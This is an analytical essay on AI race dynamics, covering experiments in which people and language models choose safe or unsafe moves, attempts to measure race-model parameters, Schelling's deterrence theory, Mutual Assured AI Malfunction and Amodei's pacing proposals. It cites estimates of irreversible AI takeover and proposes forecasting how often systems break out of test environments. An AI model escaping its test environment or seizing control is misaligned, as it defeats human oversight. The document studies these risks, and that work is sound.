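Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them that each represented a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and position. A safe move earned 1 point against a safe move and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a safe move and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20 percent chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players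 shared them.

The risk was private, falling only on the winner, however unsafe the loser had been. A winner that had made only unsafe moves lost all its earnings from the race with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally smaller if the winner had made some safe moves. The table shows what players could expect if each kept to one move throughout a race of average length, nine rounds.

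| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onwards, participants made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe moves.

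The payoffs make the first failure less surprising. With a maximum risk of either 60 or 90 percent, players who never change their move are in a coordination game. But players who can change it can beat a rival who is always safe, in both groups, by making a single unsafe move in nine rounds. Even in the 90 percent group, this carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. It is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

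Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model's predictions. Its members made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for personal characteristics. The groups also took part on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

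The results also fit poorly with the theory of imitation. When players copy success closely, the evolutionary model predicts that almost all of them will play unsafely at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, and almost none at 90 percent. To match the participants' behavior, Fernández Domingos and Han had to reduce β to 0.01, which gives a player only a 62 percent chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more. The experiment could not directly test whether people copy successful strategies, because each participant played only one race and saw only one rival.

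### What participants reacted to

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe move. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. If only the rival had been unsafe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high as if both players had been safe (a coefficient of 0.61). That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to 65 percent.

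When both players had just made safe moves, being one step ahead had a coefficient of −0.30, which lowers a 50 percent probability of an unsafe move to about 43 percent. This result was barely statistically significant. For a player who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead was positive. In a simpler regression with one effect of position for all situations, the effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. People who often make unsafe moves also tend to get ahead, which could hide a tendency for leading to make players more cautious.

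The paper's title attributes unsafe development to falling behind, but the game's rules provide another explanation for that pattern. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn more points in every round by making unsafe moves, at no risk. A trailing player may have been trying to catch up or may have given up on the prize.

The response to the rival is stronger evidence, although it also depends on the method. The coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed significance in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. They also warn against reading any of these coefficients as causal. A rival's last move was partly a response to the player's own earlier moves, a problem that also arises in studies of military budgets. An experimenter could solve it by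 secretly replacing the rival with a computer that made unsafe moves at random times.

Participants took more risks after their rival did, which resembles Richardson's reaction term. But they could see the rival's move immediately and change their own in the next round, whereas laboratories rarely see each other's safety work and may need months to change course. The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds, while a laboratory has employees, investors and lawyers who can restrain its managers or push them on.

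The comparison is also limited because the risk was private, so a player's unsafe moves endangered only that player. If the risk were shared, people might react more strongly to a rival's unsafe move, because their own caution would no longer fully protect them. They might also become more cautious, because their recklessness would endanger others. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and modellers cannot take a coefficient from it to apply to laboratories.

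### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compares language models playing the game with the human participants. Seven models each supplied 60 records of play. The table shows how often they made unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
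| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Individual models varied far less in their play than people did. A clustering program sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play, and people appeared in all of them. Claude Opus 5 appeared in only two, and GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns 95 percent of the time.

Some models responded to the maximum risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash made only unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but 54 percent of its moves were unsafe when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always making unsafe moves to almost always making safe ones.

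GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people, but it reacted differently to its rival. The rival's last move contributed only 7 percent of the information that a statistical model used to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices, compared with 48 percent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, although it was unsafe much less often.

Instructions affected the models much more than measured attitudes to risk affected people. The share of unsafe moves was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive was very willing to take risks than when they described the executive as very cautious. They also ran races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models, and found no consistent change as the number of players grew.

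It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. In a separate test, its choices depended on which of two arbitrary letters stood for the safe move. A researcher who used such a model in place of human participants could therefore mistake an effect of the wording for a reaction to a rival.

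## Can the parameters of AI race models be measured?

People playing an online game for a few pounds are a poor guide to how laboratories behave, so modellers need figures from the laboratories themselves. Researchers can estimate a parameter by finding the value that best fits the model to recorded data, or calibrate it by choosing the value that makes the model reproduce a target, which may itself be a guess. Almost all the numbers in AI race models are calibrated or simply assumed.

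### First-mover advantage

In the RAND model, the first-mover advantage is A − B, the gap between what the first and second countries get. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but that total doesn't determine how two countries would divide it. If the total is 20, the advantage is 2 when they get 11 and 9, and 18 when they get 19 and 1. The model also combines the gains from developing AGI with the gains from using it, although a country could be slow to develop AGI but quick to use it.

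For companies, the natural measure is how much revenue a laboratory gains by taking the lead. A laboratory can win and lose the lead within one quarter, so quarterly revenue is too coarse. Weekly usage figures such as OpenRouter's would be better, but they describe competition for today's customers. Nobody has built AGI yet, so there are no data on the payoffs that matter most in the models, such as a lasting military advantage.

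### The trade of safety for speed

Gan assumes that a laboratory working at full speed gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and that quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the pace. On these assumptions, a laboratory that moved 10 percent of its compute from capability to safety would need 19.3 months instead of 18 to complete the period of development that Gan studies, and would learn about safety 37 percent faster. The laboratory could check the 19.3 months against its own training records. The 37 percent is harder to check because it depends on an assumed learning curve, and nobody has a unit for knowledge about safety.

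The split between safety and capability research is hard to observe. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation, the AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling the two apart, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects are a mixture. Its projection for a rule that reserves 25 percent of compute for safety assumes that this work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly, so a fifth of the safety budget would in effect be capability research. It proposes making companies publish what they do with the reserved compute, so that a company that used it to get ahead would share the gains with its rivals. Auditors can check whether a company has published its results, but they cannot check how much safer those results have made its systems.

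Delays are easier to date, but a delay's length may overstate the progress lost. OpenAI's researchers could continue other work during its two-week pause in the summer of 2026, so the pause may have set them back by less than two weeks.

### The hazard rate

Published estimates of the danger differ widely, partly because forecasters were answering different questions. The AI Futures Project gives a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go through the takeoff at full speed. The takeoff here is the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, and medians in surveys of AI researchers are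 5 to 10 percent. Over 18 months, a 75 percent chance corresponds to a constant hazard of 7.7 percent a month, and a 5 percent chance to 0.3 percent a month.

Researchers cannot yet measure the hazard from experience. Three years without a disaster would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a constant hazard above 8.3 percent a month, which is higher than any of these estimates. The hazard is also unlikely to be constant. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, when systems would be far more capable than today's. Smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, are common enough to count, but estimating the hazard of disaster from their frequency would require knowing how many occur for every disaster, and nobody has observed that ratio.

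Risk is easier to measure in aviation. American regulators limit an aircraft's chance of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and engineers can support such a figure by testing parts and counting flights. Because a single AI catastrophe could be irreversible, the AI Futures Project wants outside assessors, with the same access as employees, to forecast each company's risk in advance. The government would then use a weighted average of these forecasts, which would be better informed but would still be opinions rather than measured frequencies.

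Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models instead of human experts to estimate capability figures for their model of how a laboratory releases a new system. They cite evidence that such panels can approach human accuracy in forecasting. However, researchers can check a forecaster's accuracy only on questions with known answers, so they cannot check it on the chance of a first catastrophe.

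### Enmity, patience and trust

Armstrong and colleagues define enmity precisely enough that researchers could ask people about it. In their model, enmity (e) is the highest chance of disaster a team would accept in order to win rather than let its rival win safely. A manager who would accept at most a 10 percent chance has an enmity of 0.1.

Enmity (e) could not be worked out from behaviour alone, because the safety level a team chooses also depends on µ, which measures how much capability matters relative to recklessness. Two teams that know neither team's capability each choose a safety level of µ/(2e). A safety level of 0.75 therefore fits a µ of 1.5 with an enmity of 1 as well as a µ of 0.75 with an enmity of 0.5.

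The discount rate is the easiest parameter to observe, because lenders and investors charge for waiting. Gan assumes 3 percent a year. A laboratory's investors may demand a return several times as high, but part of that return compensates them for risk. If that risk includes an AI disaster, a model that also has a hazard rate counts the risk of disaster twice.

Even when every other parameter is known, the outcome of a race can depend on what each firm believes about its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, whether a race ever ends can depend on whether each firm is 8 or 18 percent sure that the other is rational. A company's internal documents might show whether its managers expect a rival to follow a pause, but they could hardly show beliefs that precisely.

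### One race, two games

An observer who sees both countries in the RAND model accelerate learns that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is positive, so each country sees some value in speed. She learns nothing about c, the shared cost of acceleration, because c does not affect a country's best response to a rival that accelerates. Yet c determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, and mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both. Observing a longer race would not help if the countries kept making the same choice for the same reason.

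An observer who sees developers racing can judge whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game only by assuming something about how players choose between equilibria. If she initially considers the two games equally likely and believes that players in a coordination game would race half the time, seeing a race should raise her probability of a prisoner's dilemma to two thirds. If she believes that distrust almost always makes players race in a coordination game, her probability should stay close to 50 percent. Mutual restraint would be more informative, because it is never an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the threat of retaliation could also produce restraint.

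Abraham and colleagues make clear that the payoffs are also perceptions. In the earlier example, with A = 10 and B = 2, suppose both governments believe that c is 1 when it is really 20. Both accelerate, and each expects a payoff of 5 but gets −14. Until the damage is done, they behave exactly as they would if they were right, so behaviour can show, at most, how dangerous the players think a race is. Jervis (1988) warned of the same mistake in decisions about war, where leaders might "see policies as safe when they actually were very dangerous".

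### A calibrated race between three laboratories

The same problem arises in Gan's more detailed model, in which three laboratories each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research during the takeoff. Delay brings more safety knowledge but also longer exposure. The value of a month, V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. With 50 percent of compute in research, V is 8.3 percent.

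Each laboratory slows down until V equals what a month of delay costs it. If a common rule sets one research share for everyone, nobody loses ground to a rival, so delay costs only the discount rate, r, which is 0.25 percent a month. For a laboratory in a race, the condition is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, and π is the share of the industry's value that the winner receives as a prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. The first term is Nr instead of r because a laboratory ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the others. That term equals 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percent.

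| Three laboratories | Compute in research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and fitted κ so that racing laboratories would choose it. Gan based the speed of learning about safety on the Project's figure of a 40 percent risk under strict regulation, but applied that figure to a 12-month pause, which is a different policy.

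The calibration determines only the product of κ and π, which must be 0.0375, so it cannot measure the first-mover advantage. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by 2.5 if the prize is half of the industry's value, and by six if the prize is a quarter.

The research share also cannot show whether laboratories are racing for a prize or doubt the danger. Gan's model assumes that laboratories know the true hazard. If real laboratories act on their own estimates of the hazard, a research share of 50 percent fits several explanations, as the table shows for a prize worth half of the industry's value.

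| Chance of disaster at full speed, as laboratories see it | V at 50% research | Effect of a one-year head start needed to explain that share |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | Multiplies the odds by 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.7% | Multiplies the odds by 1.1 |
| 11.8% | 0.75% | None |
| 10% | 0.63% | No value fits |

Laboratories that put the chance of disaster at about 12 percent would do this much research even if speed did not improve their chances of winning the prize. Those that put it at 10 percent would do more. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are about 10 percent or lower.

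### What the calibration can teach

The exercise can still rule out some combinations of beliefs. If laboratories accept a 75 percent risk, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses together cannot fully explain why they spend half their compute on research, because they account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent. The laboratories must have some other motive, possibly a contest for the prize.

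It is less certain how much the contest explains. When Gan removes the contest first, the gap in disaster risk between racing and the common rule shrinks by 91 percent. When Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, removing the contest accounts for 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. The discount rate also affects how much of the difference between a racing laboratory's loss from a month's delay and the loss under the common rule comes from the contest. The contest supplies 94 percent of that difference at a rate of 3 percent a year and would supply 72 percent at 12 percent.

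Other results vary less. If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. A milder limit adopted by one laboratory also achieves between a quarter and a third of what it would achieve if all three adopted it. Gan uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. If audits led every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, they would also do more research, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. If instead they all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of the common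 rule.

Even the number of laboratories, which an outsider can count, has a large effect. Two laboratories would put 11 percent of their compute into research, while four would put in the maximum of 95 percent. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a company slightly behind the frontier counts as a competitor.

The 69-month figure depends on assumptions far outside anyone's experience. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, however slowly the laboratories do research. By month 69, each laboratory would have about 2,900 times its starting compute, so 0.06 percent of its supply would be more than it had at the start.

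The calibration also fails to fit in several cases. No value of κ makes laboratories choose a 50 percent research share if any of the following is true:

- The takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- The risk that remains after the 12-month pause is above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having advanced systems in use rather than from training stronger ones.

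The limit on takeoff length is the most awkward, because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. In a nine-month takeoff, the danger is concentrated in less time, so spending fewer months exposed is worth more and V is lower. V also peaks at a research share of 16 percent and then declines. The condition for equilibrium at 50 percent is then met at the worst nearby choice instead of the best, and a laboratory would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as it can. If κ stays at its original value, laboratories still race in a nine-month takeoff, putting 95 percent of their compute into research.

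### Asking the players

Since behaviour does not reveal which game the players are in, a researcher might ask them what they prefer. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Plous (1985) surveyed the US Senate and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, reviewed both governments' declarations, and concluded that the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, as Plous (1993) defined it in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, each side considers mutual reductions the best outcome and disarming while the other arms the worst, but believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

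The RAND model can represent this. Suppose each country believes c is 2 but thinks the other believes it is 1. Each expects its rival to accelerate regardless, so it expects a payoff of 4 from accelerating and 2.4 from holding back. Both accelerate, although both would prefer that they both hold back and get 6 each. To an outside observer, their behavior looks the same as in a prisoner's dilemma.

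The surveys were indirect, and the people who stood in for Soviet leaders may not have thought like them. For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted, which measures the leaders' reputations more than their preferences. Plous also thought that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War and later changed, so an old survey could be misleading.

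AI executives have answered a similar question in public. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, asked in January 2026 whether he would back a pause that every competitor joined, replied "I think so". This suggests a coordination game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rivals paused. Amodei answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." This answer alone is less informative, because players in both games prefer a general pause to a general race.

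Both answers may be cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make without losing anything or making a commitment. In both RAND games, a country is better off if its rival holds back, whatever the country itself does, so even a player that intends to race has a reason to sound cooperative. Executives also have regulators, employees and customers to impress. Breaking a promise could damage their reputations, but they can safely promise to pause if everyone else does, because they won't have to pause as long as someone else keeps going.

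Other statements are just as hard to interpret. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, but these employees do not set their companies' pace. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one laboratory. A company could take this position either because it wanted everyone to slow down or because it did not want to slow down alone.

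Actions can be more informative than words. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) put people in either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma and tested two strategies against them. One strategy matched their behaviour throughout, while the other cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched their behaviour. Matching alone kept the competition going in both games. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory could run a similar test by announcing a pause of fixed length and watching whether its rivals slowed down.

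### Data that would identify the parameters

Such a pause could also help separate κ from π. In Gan's model with three evenly matched laboratories, if one slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is more than half of the industry's value and speed up when it is less. Their response would have to be visible in their compute, because launch dates depend on decisions made months earlier.

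A researcher could measure the commercial part of the first-mover advantage by comparing models that barely take first place on Epoch AI's index with models that barely miss it. The two groups are almost equally good, so if the first attracts many more customers, the difference probably comes from being first rather than from being better.

Regulation could generate data on the trade-off between safety and speed. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should have to spend about 5 percent of their compute on published safety research at first, and perhaps 25 percent later. If the government raised the requirement for different companies at different times, researchers could compare how fast each company's capabilities grew before and after the change. Auditors inside the companies would record the share of compute spent on safety, which modellers now have to assume.

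The best available data on the hazard rate may be forecasts of less serious events. Assessors could predict how often each company's systems will break out of a test environment in the next six months and compare their predictions with what happens. A good record would be a reason to take an assessor's estimate of the probability of catastrophe more seriously, although skill at predicting frequent failures may not extend to something that has never happened. Managers could test their beliefs about rivals the same way, by writing down before a pause how likely they think each competitor is to pause too.

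## Schelling's informal reasoning and proposals to deter an AI race

A manager predicting whether a competitor will pause has to imagine how that competitor will interpret her own moves. Thomas Schelling spent much of his career on such problems, mostly without solving equations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, and each considers what expectations its own actions will create. Much of the current argument about slowing AI is similarly informal.

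### How Schelling worked

Schelling usually started from a small example. In the 1956 essay, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he simply says that $16,000 is his limit, so he makes a binding bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. This commitment gives the buyer bargaining power by restricting his own choices. It works only if the seller learns of the bet and has not already made a similar one.

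By 1958 Schelling was calling for a complete "reorientation" of game theory towards bargaining, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*. He drew payoff tables, but often to show how little they settled. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he asked people to choose heads or tails without talking to their partner. If both chose heads, player A would get $3 and player B $2. If both chose tails, A would get $2 and B $3. If they differed, neither would get anything. Heads favoured A, yet 16 of the 22 A's and 15 of the 22 B's chose it. Heads was the better choice for the B's because, given how the A's chose, it was worth an average of $1.45 to a B (2 × 16/22), while tails was worth $0.82 (3 × 6/22).

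The payoffs don't favour heads, because swapping both the players and the sides of the coin leaves the game unchanged. In the one equilibrium that treats the players alike, each picks his better-paying side 60 percent of the time and gets $1.20 on average. Schelling's respondents, paired at random, would have averaged $1.66 as A and $1.25 as B. Both averages are higher than $1.20 because people say "heads or tails" in that order, and each player could expect the other to notice. Schelling called an answer that stands out in this way a focal point. He thought nobody could deduce from payoffs alone which understandings players would reach, any more than one could prove by logic that a joke was funny.

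Schelling also asked how anyone could credibly threaten a disaster that would hurt both sides. A government that would lose 100 in a war can't credibly threaten to start one over an island worth 10. But it can move its troops dangerously close to the enemy's and create a 5 percent risk of a war that nobody intends, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. The government's expected loss is 5, so the risk is worth taking to get the island. A rival that runs the same risk but values the island at 3 does better to give way.

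*Arms and Influence* (1966) describes how such threats fail. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and each action is not much worse than the one before. Schelling also observed that a gunman's threat to shoot if you take another step deters you only if you are confident that he won't shoot if you stop.

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which treats arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. Two governments can cooperate in this way without a treaty, with each holding back a weapon and watching whether the other does too.

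Game theorists later formalized several of these ideas. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, crediting Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

Schelling's record as an adviser is less encouraging. According to Military Strategy Magazine, he advised the Pentagon official John McNaughton on the Vietnam War, especially the bombing campaign of 1965. American officials hoped that gradually heavier bombing would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South, but it did not. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) treats Schelling's work on bargaining as typical of an American preference for technical fixes and military force over political insight. An opponent may read a move differently from how it was intended, and the example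 about house buyers doesn't help predict when that will happen.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The main attempt to apply Cold War deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence must expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

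Rivals have a motive to sabotage a state's attempt to build superintelligence, because the state may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals also have the means, because AI projects are vulnerable and states already have capabilities that threaten them. A government that understands this should see little point in making the attempt.

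Nuclear retaliation comes after the attack it was meant to prevent, so a government has to convince its enemy that it would retaliate even when doing so could no longer save anyone. This is why commitment mattered so much to Schelling. A threat to disable a rival's AI project is easier to believe, because the state making it would gain something by carrying it out. Doing so would also risk much less than a nuclear war, as long as the rival didn't escalate. But a milder punishment deters less. A country that loses a data centre can build another, so it may decide that the risk is worth taking.

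The two cases also differ in timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after a first strike with its surviving missiles, but a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence has probably waited too long. It therefore has to act on a forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the charge that they are recommending attacks on other countries' AI facilities by saying that they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, as analysts of MAD did without advocating nuclear war. They contrast MAIM with calls for one state to seize a monopoly through superintelligence. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because the paper also gives advice on how to build a stable deterrence regime. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project that also relies on the threat of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

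### Mistaken alarms, vague lines and early strikes

Deterrence of this kind requires governments to know what their rivals are building. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Assessments of what AI systems can do are also imprecise and often wrong.

Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if a rival's bid for superintelligence succeeds and 20 if it disables the project, mainly because the rival may hit back. It should act when it thinks the chance that the bid is real, meaning that it would succeed if left alone, is above 20 percent. The government initially puts that chance at 10 percent. Its intelligence agencies raise an alarm for 80 percent of real bids and 20 percent of harmless projects. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18),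 or 31 percent. The government therefore acts, but more than two-thirds of the projects it disables in this situation are harmless.

These mistakes also weaken the threat. A country that gives up its bid still has a 20 percent chance of losing its data centre, so it has less reason to comply, like someone facing a gunman who may shoot even if she stops. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making destabilising projects easier to distinguish from acceptable ones, for instance through inspections. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 20 to 2 percent, an alarm would be right about four times out of five.

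Inspectors still need to know what to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that carries out AI research without any human involvement. A ban on such research would resemble the limits that Schelling thought adversaries could keep without a treaty. Armies in the Second World War could settle on using no gas at all, whereas a rule that allowed some gas would have had no obvious stopping place. "No human involvement" is an equally clear line, but a state can get very close to it without crossing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. No government would risk a war because the figure had risen to 81 percent, and the same will be true at 95, so a government, like Schelling's parent, might never find a good moment to object.

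Critics also fear that MAIM would reward whoever acts early. Schelling described a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. This applies only partly to AI, because disabling a rival's project does little to protect one's own from retaliation. The fear of being overtaken creates a stronger pressure to act early, and Rendall and colleagues trace the idea that this fear causes war back to Thucydides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

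The strength of the pressure depends on the speed of progress. In the example above, suppose that the government could find out for certain by waiting another month, but that a real bid might by then be impossible to stop. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the average loss from waiting is 8.6, compared with 20 from acting at once. The government should wait unless the chance is above about 56 percent. MAIM therefore looks fairly stable if AI improves gradually, but dangerous if AI can improve itself within weeks, which is the situation MAIM is supposed to prevent.

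A state that fears losing might also deploy its own system too soon, as in Tan's suicide region. In his Lowy Institute article, Tan concludes that the logic of MAD no longer holds because of the advantage of being first to AGI. This is a serious objection to the hope that mutual fear alone will produce a stalemate, but Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that MAIM can discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation "if carefully maintained". They want states to agree in advance on how to respond to each kind of provocation. Such an agreement might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not give states more time.

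### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

A developer can restrain itself and hope that rivals follow, instead of threatening them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that the slowdown he called for in September would not mean halting training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for others.

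In Schelling's terms, admitting evaluators was a well-chosen opening move because it required little of Anthropic, rivals could easily copy it, and they could see whether Anthropic had kept its word. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any later promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so the quick response to this step is weak evidence that rivals would match one that demanded more of them.

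On 30 November, according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and suspended general releases of new frontier models. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. No rival had visibly slowed down in response. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, though a slowdown would take time to show up in launch dates.

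Amodei expects other companies to follow Anthropic's example mainly because they compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, so they reciprocate without any threat of retaliation. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that a leader also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pulls its rivals into two races at once, and that the safety standards it sets are still far too low. He also suspects that some applicants praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead rivals about what attracts talent.

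Other critics focus on who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement to slow down could preserve its lead. But a leading company has more to lose by slowing down alone, so Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than the same delay by a company in fourth place would be.

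Amodei wants the United States to slow down but also to keep its lead over China, partly through export controls on chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* assesses this tension using the model by Roussel and colleagues. In one of the model's four situations, called Subversion, the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. The laggard stops doing so when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips does not increase that fear. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". An offer of restraint combined with export controls is easy to read that way, whatever Amodei meant.

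### Would a mutual pause hold?

Suppose two laboratories agree to pause, and each expects a payoff of 10 if both keep the agreement. If one secretly continues working, it takes 0.5 from its rival's payoff each month until the rival finds out, and then both race. If both cheat, neither gains a lead. Cheating by either laboratory also risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

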